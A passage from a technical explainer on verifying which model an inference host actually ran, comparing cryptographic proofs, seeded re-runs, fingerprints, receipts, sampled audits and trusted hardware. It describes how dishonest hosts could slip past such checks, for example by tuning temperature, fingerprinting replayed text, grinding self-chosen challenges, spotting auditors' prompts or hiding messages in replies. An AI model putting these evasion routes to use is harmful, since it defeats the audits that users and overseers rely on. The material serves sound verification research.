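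The fast C++ verifier has no such guarantee. Its agreement with the Lean verifier on the test proofs is good evidence that it works on proofs from an honest prover. But an attacker would look for a malformed proof that the C++ program accepts because it skips a check or gets one wrong, and the tests may contain nothing like it. Ticong reports that Claude helped optimize the verification software. An auditor can use the C++ program for routine checks and run the Lean verifier on any disputed proof.

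The formal proofs also do not cover the prover. A bug in the prover cannot make a false reply pass a correct verifier, because soundness holds against any prover, even a malicious one. But it could cause honest proofs to fail, or it could leak the weights, for example by reusing random numbers that should be fresh. The verifier would not detect a leak, which is a serious risk for closed models.

People still have to check that the paper, the Lean code and the running programs match, because Lean will accept a correct proof about a transformer even if that transformer is missing a step. Help Net Security reports that the release includes an interactive visualizer to help people read the Lean statements. According to Ticong, the repository is labelled an unmaintained research artifact, so readers who find a discrepancy may have to fix it themselves.

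Sable's constraint system has no machine-checked proof, and Solberg names one as a goal for future work. Such a proof would have to rule out every gap of the kind that Solberg found through forgeries and random searches during development.

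## The difference between the proved model and the served model

A proof from Sable or FlashProve covers the integer version of a model, while hosts normally serve the model in floating-point arithmetic. In Anthropic's cost comparison, the server ran Llama 4 Maverick in FP8, according to Help Net Security, while the proof covered an integer version of a 4-bit copy. Two such models often pick different tokens, so an honest host usually can't prove the reply it sent. Part of the difficulty is that repeated runs of floating-point inference on the same input don't always give the same result.

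### Why floating-point results vary

Many models use bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 256 + 1 therefore falls halfway between two available values, 256 and 258, and the usual rounding rule picks 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, so

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

GPUs reduce this problem by keeping the running total of a matrix product in a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how they then round the finished total to BF16 before storing it. This rounding can magnify a tiny difference. If one order of addition gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the stored results are 256 and 258.

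In Qwen2.5-32B, many of these totals have 5,120 terms. A kernel can add the terms in one long run, or it can split them into, say, four parts, add each part on a different section of the GPU, and combine the subtotals. Splitting helps keep the GPU busy when it has few rows to process. The serving software therefore chooses a kernel according to the shape of the matrices, which depends on how many requests the server is handling at once.

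Cankaya tested this with unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program for running models. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the GPU type, software, number format and batch size were held fixed. Changing the number of other requests in the batch generally changed the results, but changing their content never did. During prefill, batch size no longer affected the results for sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens. During decoding, it still did, although neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results.

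The only truly random results came from certain kernels for integer-compressed weights, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Repeated runs of a compressed Qwen3 8B diverged with one such kernel but agreed exactly with a different kernel for the same format.

An honest host can often reproduce its own reply, provided it recorded the batch size at every step and kept the same hardware and software. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a check that tolerates small numerical differences, describes bitwise reproducibility as rarely achievable in practice. The two findings are compatible because Cankaya controlled all the conditions, and an outside checker usually doesn't know them.

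A host can also use kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, where Horace He worked on the problem, built such kernels in 2025. Cankaya says they reduce throughput by about 20%, but notes that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for similar kernels in its V4 technical report. Much of the slowdown probably comes from kernels that haven't been tuned yet, although DeepSeek's claim is self-reported.

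Floating-point inference is hard to prove even when fixed kernels make it repeatable, because a proof of the exact result would have to reproduce each GPU's arithmetic. When adding, for example, an A100 aligns eight products and the running total to the largest exponent among them and cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window. Its circuits for exponentials and square roots can differ from the correctly rounded result by up to two units in the last digit. To imitate the exponential circuit in software, Cankaya stored the circuit's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. Other GPU generations use different windows and approximations, so a proof system would need separate equations for each generation.

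These small differences affect the text only where two tokens nearly tie, but a single changed token can change everything after it. Researchers who measure the differences therefore usually give both versions the same text and compare their predictions at every position, so that one early disagreement doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

### How far the integer versions depart from the originals

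Solberg made this comparison at 296,815 positions of WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same greedy token as the BF16 model at 86.3% of them. Its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is defined as

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The BF16 model scored 5.151, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1/5.151, or 19.4%. The integer version scored 5.580, or 17.9%.

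A change of greedy token is often harmless. The BF16 model's first choice matched the article's next token at 62.0% of positions, and the integer version's did at 60.4%. The two disagreed at 13.7% of positions, but accuracy fell by only 1.6 points because, where they disagreed, often both were wrong and sometimes only the integer version was right.

Solberg also tested two common ways of compressing a model to 8 bits, FP8 and an integer scheme called SmoothQuant. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of correct answers on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

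| Model | Version | Perplexity compared with BF16 | Same greedy token as BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | – | – | 83.2 | 88.6 |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0 | 88.4 |
| | SmoothQuant | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| | Sable's integer version | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | – | – | 81.8 | 93.9 |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9 | 94.3 |
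| | SmoothQuant | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8 | 94.2 |
| | Sable's integer version | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | – | – | 79.6 | 92.7 |
| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3 | 92.2 |
| | SmoothQuant | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5 | 92.1 |
| | Sable's integer version | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0 | 91.4 |

On the two Qwen3 models, the integer version stays within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU and 1.7 points on GSM8K. This loss is modest but clearly larger than the loss from ordinary 8-bit compression, so 8-bit weights can't be its main cause.

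To find the reason, Solberg made the steps of the integer version more precise one at a time. On Qwen2.5-32B, storing queries and keys with 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the perplexity gap. A more exact softmax, a more exact SiLU and a different calibration text made almost no difference, so nearly two thirds of the gap remains unexplained. On Qwen3-32B, most of the loss came from the rounding before the last matrix product of each layer. A host could recover some of the accuracy on Qwen2.5-32B by using 12-bit queries and keys, but Solberg estimates that this would lengthen proving by about 30% for 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384.

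Benchmark scores can also hide changes in behaviour. When Solberg gave Qwen3-32B the GSM8K problems, the BF16 model began 92 of its 1,319 answers (7%) in a rambling step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see..."). The integer version began 527 (40%) that way, but its score was only 1.7 points lower. SmoothQuant raised the count to 324 without lowering the score. An auditor studying how this model talks would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the version tested. Solberg prompted the models without their usual chat format, so the effect may be weaker in an ordinary chat service.

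The same amount of rounding error can also change more answers in one model than in another. On MMLU questions, the typical lead of the best answer over the runner-up was 8.3 logit units for Qwen2.5-32B and under 6 for both Qwen3 models. The integer versions shifted that lead by roughly 2 units in all three models, which reversed more answers in the Qwen3 models because their leads were smaller.

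Agreement figures from different systems don't show which conversion method is better, because the tests used different models and reference runs. FlashProve's greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4% on another. Both rates are lower than Sable's 13.7%, but Anthropic used another model and, as Solberg notes, ran no task benchmarks. Lim and Yong found agreement of 84.8 to 84.9% for TinyLlama over 334,705 positions. They compared the integer version with a 32-bit run in the same software, so it might agree more or less often with a commercial host's copy.

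### Why a mismatch is not evidence of substitution

A disagreement rate of 6.8% per token sounds small, but it makes a complete match very unlikely. If every token disagreed independently at that rate, the chance that 200 tokens in a row agreed would be

0.932²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000076,

which is below one in a million. At 9.4% it would be about three in a billion.

The independence assumption is too simple, because disagreements cluster where the next word is hard to predict. A model's own replies are also probably easier to predict than Wikipedia articles. Even with a disagreement rate of only 2%, however, fewer than one 200-token reply in fifty would match throughout. Ticong reports a consistent result from a test at Anthropic. Researchers used the integer model to score 192 stored replies from conventional floating-point inference, without making full proofs, and none of the replies had the integer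 model's top-scoring token at every position.

An auditor who ran the same comparison on a suspicious host would therefore learn almost nothing from a failure, because the genuine model and a cheap substitute both fail nearly every time. If the auditor thought there was a 10% chance that the host was cheating, the estimate should still be about 10% after a failure. So Ticong describes the result as a compatibility problem between two methods of inference, which doesn't establish that a provider swapped the model.

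Even a large departure from the expected text can have an innocent cause. *DiFR* describes a bug in Anthropic's own inference service that prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled. The bug degraded replies for weeks before anyone noticed, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A host with such a bug can run the right weights and still serve text that the model would rarely produce.

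A host might try to get around the mismatch by answering the user in floating point and later running the integer version on the same prompt to produce a proof. That proof would be valid, but only for the second reply. Lim and Yong point out that a proof of such a replay is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place. The user would therefore have no evidence about the text they read. To give useful proofs, the host has to change either what it serves or the claim it proves.

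### Serving the integer version

The most direct solution is to send users the integer version's replies. Each proof then covers the exact text the user received and, in Sable's case, the random draws and the stopping point.

Integer arithmetic also removes the dependence on batch size, because whole numbers have the same sum in any order. Solberg wrote a serving engine that handles many requests together and computes each one exactly as it would if that request were alone. The engine can use the GPU's floating-point circuits for some of this work. A 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly, and Sable's attention scores never exceed about 4.1 million, so adding them up involves no rounding.

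Solberg compared the engine with the SGLang serving program on one GPU, using prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Decoding speed, 1 request | Decoding speed, 32 requests | Wait for the first tokens, 32 requests | Overall speed, 32 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integer version | 27.5 tokens/s | 428.5 tokens/s | 38.8 s | 212.9 tokens/s |
| FP8 | 25.3 tokens/s | 542.0 tokens/s | 14.6 s | 365.7 tokens/s |
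| BF16 | 21.0 tokens/s | 269.7 tokens/s | 23.2 s | 195.5 tokens/s |

For a single request, the integer version decodes slightly faster than FP8. With 32 requests, its overall speed is 58% of FP8's, mostly because the engine takes much longer to read the prompts. Solberg's engine reads only two prompts at a time, so better software could probably narrow the gap. (The BF16 model is slow in this test partly because its weights leave too little memory to process all 32 requests at once.)

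The slowdown is small compared with the time needed to generate a proof, but it affects every reply that the host might later have to prove. The host generates proofs only for the replies that someone checks.

The accuracy loss may be harder for customers to accept. Those who ask for Qwen2.5-32B would get a model whose output differs from the developer's version on about one in seven tokens of ordinary text, and evaluators would have to decide which version to test. A host could offer the integer version as a separate product for customers who want proofs, but those proofs would not cover the floating-point product that everyone else uses.

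### Accepting tokens that are close enough

A host that wants to keep serving in floating point can use FlashProve's optional, looser policy, which accepts tokens other than the integer model's top choice if they fall within configured limits. The host does not have to change its serving software.

One simple rule of this kind would accept any token whose logit is at most a fixed distance below the highest, though FlashProve's rule may differ. In the earlier example, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome" had logits 2, 1 and 0. A distance of 0.5 accepts only "Paris", and a distance of 1.5 also accepts "Lyon". A small distance rejects many honest replies, while a large one accepts text from other sources.

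Solberg's figures suggest that a rule loose enough to accept honest floating-point replies would also accept replies from compressed copies. If the check counts how often a reply departs from the integer version's greedy token, the expected rate for the BF16 model is 13.7%, or about 27 tokens in a 200-token reply. The FP8 copy differs from the BF16 model at 4.5% of positions, so it differs from the integer version at no more than 13.7 + 4.5 = 18.2% of positions, or about 36 tokens, and may well differ at fewer. Chance moves these counts by about five tokens either way. An auditor who allows 42 mismatches would reject hardly any honest replies but would also accept most replies from the FP8 copy. These rates come from Wikipedia text and would differ in a chat, but the two models' counts would probably still overlap.

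A looser check is better at exposing a much weaker model, whose choices depart from the advertised model's more often, but its effectiveness also depends on the text. Almost any competent model completes "The capital of France is" in the same way, so a short factual answer passes regardless of which one wrote it. A long, unusual reply gives more evidence. But as Ticong notes, passing such a check doesn't establish how the text was generated. A person could have written it, provided each token stays within the limits.

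The limits also let the host choose among acceptable texts. If either of two tokens would pass at 20 positions in a reply, the host has about a million texts to choose from. Sable's exact rules are meant to remove that choice. Cankaya cites research on the risk that an operator could use this leeway to hide messages in ordinary-looking replies.

Sampled replies need even more leeway. At temperature 1, an honest host should answer "Rome" about 9% of the time in the example, so a verifier that doesn't know the random draw has to accept "Rome" along with the other two cities. Knowing the seed lets a verifier be much stricter, because it can work out which token should have been drawn and allow only for rounding. Fingerprints such as *TOPLOC* also tolerate rounding, but they compare numbers from inside the model instead of tokens, and the verifier needs the weights.

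### Proving floating-point steps within error limits

Song's FlashProve-Next takes the opposite approach to Sable's by keeping the floating-point model that the host already runs. It proves that individual steps of the model's computation were correct to within rounding error.

The host first publishes a commitment to the weights in the number format it actually uses, and an error limit for each type of operation. It then serves users with its normal software, while small added routines record the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. After the reply, a separate program commits to these records. A hash of the commitment selects random blocks and reply tokens for checking. Blocks that take more computation are more likely to be selected.

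For each selected block, the proof calculates a reference result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within a published error limit. Suppose a block adds 256, 1 and 1, and the limit is 2. The reference result is 258, so a recorded output of 256 or 258 passes and 200 fails. If the GPU recorded 256, the check of the next block starts from 256.

Song's limits can be tight because each check starts afresh from the recorded numbers and has to allow for the rounding error of only one operation. In a comparison of two complete runs, small differences in layer 1 carry through the later layers, which is why Sable's integer version produces a different greedy token at one position in seven. For a selected reply token, the proof recalculates the logits from the last recorded row and checks that the token follows the published sampling rule.

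Checking only a sample makes the guarantee statistical. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest host could make many attempts in private and submit only one that passes, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the probability that one passes to about 2⁻⁴¹. The default settings use three groups of 105 samples.

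The default threshold of one half applies to the computation as well as to the tokens, so the proof also doesn't rule out that a host skipped just under half of the work in one of the checked categories. Song argues that the common ways of saving money alter much more of the computation than that. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically every block wrong. When Song compressed all of a model's matrix products, operations accounting for 68% of the computation fell outside the error limits. Counting connected operations together raised the share to 100%. The method can therefore detect weight compression, which a looser token check would often miss.

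Song's guarantee offers much less to someone who studies what a model says. A sentence of 15 tokens makes up 7.5% of a 200-token reply, so even a threshold of one tenth gives no assurance that the model wrote every sentence. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the text by a host that has already run the full computation, whereas Sable's proof would fail if a single token were different. That difference matters more than the accuracy Sable gives up to an auditor who wants to quote a reply as evidence of a model's behaviour.

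Such a system must also reliably accept honest computations. Song checked about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows from other operations, using five models on recent NVIDIA GPUs, and found no false rejections. If the blocks were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true rejection rate of about 1.6 per million blocks. At 315 checks per reply, about one honest reply in 2,000 could then fail. Song's target is one in a million. Meeting that target therefore depends on the mathematical error analysis, which guarantees acceptance only if the GPU's kernels stay within their published limits. Someone also has to confirm that those limits are no wider than the hardware requires.

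It isn't clear yet how much computing time a proof for a large model would take. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time, with only 153 samples, a random seed supplied from outside and a weaker error bound of 2⁻²⁰. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a model about fifty times larger in 92.5 seconds, although it doesn't hide the weights. Song reports a reduced development run for the larger Qwen3-4B. A demonstration with Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.49 seconds and left the checked weights visible, which would be no drawback for an open-weight model. But it covers only one of the six kinds of statement that Song's verifier can check, so it probably doesn't show how long a complete proof would take.

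FlashProve-Next is a preprint by Song, a single independent researcher. Song has published the code and marks each claim as proved, measured, assumed or still open, which makes the work easier to review than most. Lean has checked 696 definitions and theorems in the project. The project still assumes that the hardware and software keep each GPU kernel within its error limit, and reviewers would have to test this separately for each model and each version of the serving program.

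## Cheaper checks by re-running, sampling or trusted hardware

An auditor can download and run an open-weight model, so they may not need a proof. A re-execution check processes the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass, which requires much less computation than generating the reply. *DiFR* puts the saving at three to five times, and *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with computers that its organisers did not control, at up to a hundred times.

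If the host serves Sable's integer version, the comparison is exact, and a single wrong token shows that the host deviated. About fifty auditors could each repeat the run for the price of one Sable proof.

A proof is still useful to people who can't repeat the run. Qwen2.5-32B takes up about 33 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight, while Sable's verifier needs one CPU core and no weights. If the weights are secret, outsiders can't re-run the model at all. A re-run also convinces only the person who did it. If an auditor reports that a host cheated, a journalist has to either trust the auditor or find a GPU and repeat the check with the same prompt, reply, settings and seed. The journalist also needs the host's signature on the reply, because the auditor could have edited it. A proof needs that signature too if it has to show who sent the reply, since anyone with the weights can prove a true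 statement about them.

### Re-running with the same seed

An auditor who knows the seed can check sampled replies much more strictly. The check in *DiFR* relies on the Gumbel-max trick, the sampling method used by vLLM and most other serving programs. The program uses the seed to generate a random number for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies that number by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and outputs the token with the highest sum.

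Suppose "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome" have logits 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1 and the seed gives the random numbers 0.1, 1.3 and 0.4. Adding each random number to its logit gives 2.1, 2.3 and 0.4, so an honest host outputs "Lyon", which has the highest sum. The auditor's GPU rounds differently and computes the logits as 2.02, 0.99 and 0.01, so its sums are 2.12, 2.29 and 0.41. The auditor scores the host's token by how far its sum falls below the highest one. "Lyon" scores 0, "Paris" would score 0.17, and "Rome" would score 1.88, far more than rounding could cause. The auditor caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

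*DiFR* tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens in each configuration. The honest configurations differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and software. The dishonest ones each changed one setting: 4-bit weights, 8-bit storage of the attention keys and values, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1, or a wrong seed. With false alarms held to 1%, the check detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting the 8-bit storage typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because more than 95% of tokens often still match under such small changes.

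When the honest runs came from different GPUs, the check was weaker on Qwen3-30B-A3B and did not reliably detect the higher temperature. Honest runs of this model in Hugging Face's software also differed from vLLM's by about as much as the 8-bit storage did, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. An auditor must also decide which honest setups to tolerate, and each one added gives a dishonest host more room to deviate undetected.

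An auditor who lacks the seed can average how improbable each token was under the reference model. For changes such as quantization, this needs roughly five to ten times as many samples as the seeded check. A host can also defeat it by tuning the temperature until the average matches the expected value. In a test on a compressed Llama 3.1 8B, this tuning reduced detection to near chance, while the seeded check still worked.

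The seeded check adds no work for the host, but someone other than the host should choose the seed, for the same reason Solberg requires a client nonce. Clients can already avoid the need for a seed by requesting greedy decoding, as the researchers did in a small study of outside hosts.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

Numbers from inside the model give more evidence per token than its text does. *TOPLOC*, for example, compares the numbers from which the model computes its logits, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these for each token.

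1. After every 32 new tokens, the host finds the 128 largest numbers in the current list, ignoring their signs. Rounding disturbs small numbers most, so the large ones are easier to reproduce.
2. The host calculates a polynomial that passes through these values at their positions, and sends its coefficients. If there were only two values, 40 at position 3 and 55 at position 8, the polynomial would be the line 31 + 3X, and the host would send just 31 and 3. The real fingerprint takes 258 bytes.
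3. The checker runs the model over the prompt and reply, finds its own 128 largest numbers and evaluates the host's polynomial at their positions.
4. The checker rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent (the power of two in a floating-point number), or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

In *TOPLOC*'s tests with several models, GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A different model produced at least 125, and a hidden instruction to praise tacos at least 67. *TOPLOC* reports no false positives or false negatives, but its thresholds were chosen after looking at the same error statistics. The margin was small for 8-bit floating-point inference, and according to the paper, slight fine-tuning or a minor change to the prompt would probably be much harder to detect.

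A fingerprint also can't show that the advertised model generated the text. A host can generate the reply with a cheaper model, run the advertised model once over the finished text and send genuine fingerprints. *TOPLOC* acknowledges this gap, and *DiFR* points out that arbitrary text passes in the same way. *DiFR* says that having to run the advertised model cancels the savings from cheating, but it also estimates that processing existing text is three to five times more efficient than generating it, so the host may still save money.

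An auditor can fix this weakness by adding the seeded token check, which uses the same pass. *DiFR* also proposes its own fingerprint, which compresses the list of internal numbers with a random matrix. This fingerprint detects 4-bit weights from two tokens, but has the same weakness when used alone.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for clients without a GPU. The client hides three extra tokens in the prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the reply, and compares the model's logits for them with values precomputed by a trusted party. Even a single step of fine-tuning changed these logits by a total of at least 471, while rounding changed them by at most 11 when the host ran the correct model. But the host must not be able to read the prompt, or it could run the correct model on those three tokens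 alone. The method therefore works only with encrypted forms of inference, which add a lot of overhead.

### Recording first and opening on request

CommitLLM, a protocol for open-weight models by Carrone, Kingston and colleagues, avoids a full re-run. According to the project's description, LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, the host generates the reply on its GPU as usual and sends a short receipt with it. If the client challenges the reply, the host opens the records behind the receipt, and a verifier checks them on a CPU against the committed weights, the configuration and the decoding rule. The host must send the receipt before it knows which replies will be challenged, because otherwise it could prepare honest records for only those replies.

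Checking a recorded matrix product takes much less work than computing it. Lim and Yong use a 1977 method, Freivalds' check, as a separate diagnostic. The verifier mixes the rows of the matrix in random proportions, as in the sumcheck example, and tests whether the mixed row times the input equals the same mixture of the outputs. A verifier who keeps the random numbers secret can prepare the mixed row once and use it for every token. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, each check then takes about 10,000 multiplications, compared with 26 million to recompute the product.

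CommitLLM's recording slows serving by 12 to 14%. A routine audit of Llama 3.1 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on a CPU, or about a quarter of a second for 200 tokens. Carrone and colleagues' summary gives no error rates, and the software is still in development, so we can't yet say how small a deviation the audit would catch. The host must also keep its records until the deadline for challenges and face a penalty for losing them, because otherwise it could avoid any audit it would fail by claiming the records were lost.

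### Checking part of one computation

In Lim and Yong's own protocol, the host proves only a sample of the computation. The host divides the run into chunks, 163 for Llama-2-70B, and commits to the numbers passed between them. The verifier then picks a few chunks at random. The host proves these plus the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the reply. On TinyLlama, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47.

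If b of the M chunks open to selection are wrong and the verifier draws s of them, the probability of missing every wrong one is

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. In the Llama-2-70B test, the verifier drew three of 161 chunks. A single wrong chunk would have been caught with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. With twenty draws and eight wrong chunks, the probability rises to 66%.

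Three draws are easily enough to catch a host that substitutes a model needing less computation, because nearly every chunk is wrong, as with Song's blocks. A host that wants to alter one reply can compute honestly up to some boundary, insert false numbers and continue honestly from there, which leaves only one wrong chunk. This can change the text, though it saves almost no computing time, and the audit would miss it 98% of the time.

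The verifier also has to choose the chunks after the host commits. If the choice is computed from a hash of the host's own commitments, the host can try new commitments in private until the selection suits it, as with any Fiat–Shamir proof. When Lim and Yong tried this on GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and with five draws the host needed fewer than two attempts on average. They therefore call for a random challenge from outside and a record that allows only one set of commitments per request.

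Proving fewer chunks doesn't shorten the model run. For Llama-2-70B, the sampled proof took 21 minutes, but the integer run that preceded it took 13.5 hours on a CPU server. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which intends to deploy the protocol.

Opening recorded numbers without proving the arithmetic between them takes even less computation. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) has the host commit to the numbers produced in each layer, and the verifier asks for openings from the layers it ranks as most important to the output. For LLaMA2, this adds 0.97% to the host's inference time, and verification takes another 0.12%, with no GPU. An opening shows that the host hasn't changed its record since committing to it, but not that the advertised model produced it. Baser and colleagues state that their protection against wrong outputs is statistical and depends on how the verifier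 chooses the layers. The scheme also needs a trusted party to set it up.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an inference by opening a few entries in its record, along random paths from the output back to the input. The method relies on the statistical property that models with different behaviour also leave clearly different records. Proving takes milliseconds instead of the minutes needed for a full proof. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, three ways of forging a record failed. A cleverer forgery might still succeed, because no cryptographic assumption rules it out.

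### Checking a random share of replies

Auditors can also check a few replies thoroughly and leave the rest alone. Suppose a host answers 10,000 requests and uses a cheaper model for 5% of them, or 500. After the host has sent its replies, an auditor selects each one for checking with a probability of 1%. If a check always exposes a substitution, the host escapes only when the auditor misses all 500:

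(1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066.

The auditor therefore catches the host with a probability of about 99.3%. This takes 100 checks on average. At 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, 100 Sable proofs would cost $6.40.

Real checks are less reliable. If a check exposes a substituted reply with probability d, the auditor selects a share a of the replies, and the host substitutes m of them, the chance of at least one detection is

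1 − (1 − a·d)ᵐ.

Guo and colleagues measured d for *IMMACULATE*, which checks how far the logits behind a reply are from those of the full-precision model. They set strict limits for flagging a deviation, to avoid accusing honest hosts. A check caught a swap to a smaller model in 42 to 99% of cases, but caught a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in only 1.3 to 10.3%. If d is 42%, the chance of catching the host in the example falls to 88%. If d is 1.3%, the chance falls to 6%, and the auditor would need about 77 times as many checks to restore it to 99.3%.

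False alarms also accumulate. If each check wrongly flags an honest reply 1% of the time, an honest host has a 63% chance of getting at least one flag in 100 checks. The auditor could require at least four flags before accusing the host, which would reduce the chance of a false accusation to about 2%. A host that substitutes 5% of its replies would still get four or more flags about 85% of the time, provided the checks catch every substitution.

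Guo and colleagues suggest about 3,000 audits a day, with up to three flags allowed. They estimate the false-alarm rate at below one in 100,000 per request, but they tested only a few thousand requests and extrapolated the rate using a statistical model of extreme values. Keeping the necessary records reduces the host's throughput by at most 1%. The prototype uses a protected area of an Intel CPU in place of the cryptographic proof, so the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Running the computation there takes 400 to 900 times as long as GPU inference.

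If the host can predict which replies the auditor will select, it can answer those honestly, and the chance of detection drops from 99.3% to zero. Guo and colleagues' auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after the reply arrives. But a host might recognise the auditor's account or its prompts, especially if the prompts come from public test sets, as they did in the experiments.

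Receipts like CommitLLM's mean the auditor doesn't need a disguise. Once the host has sent a receipt with every reply, the auditor can check a random sample of all traffic. But the auditor then has to read other people's prompts, unless customers do the checking themselves.

Random checks also work poorly against rare substitutions. If the host substitutes only ten replies in 10,000, such as those about a sponsor's medicine, 1% sampling has a less than 10% chance of catching at least one. The chance of catching a single substituted reply is 1%, so a user who depends on one particular answer needs that answer checked. An auditor who suspects substitutions on a particular topic can check those requests more often. If 200 of the requests concern the medicine, checking each with a probability of one quarter takes about 50 checks and finds at least one of the ten substitutions 94% of the time.

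Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. Lim and Yong calculate that cheating is unprofitable only when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain. With their 1.9% chance of finding one wrong chunk, the penalty has to be about 54 times the gain if every request is audited, and 537 times if one in ten is. *INTELLECT-2*'s organisers rewarded valid batches of work, penalised invalid ones and could check a random selection. Fines may do little to deter a host that alters a reply for political reasons, because its gain isn't measured in money.

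### Settling a dispute between two hosts

A client can also send the same request to two hosts and investigate only if their replies differ, an approach known as refereed delegation. Anchuri and colleagues present one such protocol, and Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, applies the approach to machine-learning programs.

Suppose two hosts disagree about a 200-token reply from a 64-layer model, which takes 12,800 layer computations. Each host commits to its intermediate results. A referee first compares the results halfway through. If they match, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the interval, and after 14 rounds one layer computation is left. The hosts agree on its input but disagree on its output. The referee runs that computation with the layer's committed weights and finds out which host was wrong.

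The client has to trust that at least one of the hosts is honest. If both serve the same compressed copy, their replies agree and the referee never gets involved. Both hosts also have to use the same arithmetic, because otherwise the search may end at a harmless rounding difference. The integer version would meet this condition, as would identical hardware and kernels with a fixed order of operations. Every request requires at least two full runs, which takes less computation than a full proof but more than auditing 1% of replies.

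### Trusting the hardware

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for attested hardware (hardware that reports which program it runs) that the company was developing with Pattern Labs.

1. As the server starts, a security chip called a trusted platform module hashes each stage of the startup and reports the final digest.
2. A separate key server compares the report with the expected software and settings. It releases the decryption keys only if they match.
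3. A small program called the loader uses the keys to decrypt the weights and prompts, and passes them to the processors that run the model. It accepts only code that carries the signature of Anthropic's build system, which requires review by several engineers.

Anthropic designed this to protect its weights and its users' data, and doesn't present it as a way for clients to find out which model answered. A host of an open-weight model could adapt it to do that by having the loader hash the checkpoint and sign each reply along with that hash. The client could check the signature in almost no time and pass the signed reply on to others. The host could keep its usual floating-point arithmetic and provide this evidence for every reply.

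In return, clients have to trust both the chip's manufacturer and the people who run the machines. Anthropic says that methods for sharing encrypted memory between the main processor and the accelerators were not yet well established, so it would rely on its computing providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. Anyone who extracts a signing key can forge reports that look exactly like genuine ones. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown from protected execution on an H100 GPU at about 20%, and note that only certain NVIDIA hardware supports it.

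### The methods side by side

| Method | What a successful check supports | Who or what it relies on | What the verifier needs | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full proof (Sable) | Every token follows from the committed weights in integer arithmetic | Cryptographic assumptions, a correct verifier and registry entry | One CPU core, no weights | 41 to 50 times the integer run |
| Re-run with the seed (*DiFR*) | Over many tokens, the replies fit the model and seed to within rounding | Whoever did the re-run | Weights, GPU, seed | One pass for the checker, nothing extra for the host |
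| Fingerprints (*TOPLOC*) | The host ran the model over this text, though the model may not have written it | Whoever did the re-run | Weights, GPU | One pass, and 258 bytes per 32 tokens |
| Receipts and later audits (Carrone and colleagues) | The opened records fit the committed weights and settings | Unpredictable challenges, and a host that must keep its records | CPU | 12 to 14% slower serving, 1.3 ms per token checked |
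| Proofs of random chunks (Lim and Yong) | The selected chunks are correct | A random choice made after the commitment, and a trusted setup | CPU, no weights | 22% of a full proof for 7 of 47 chunks |
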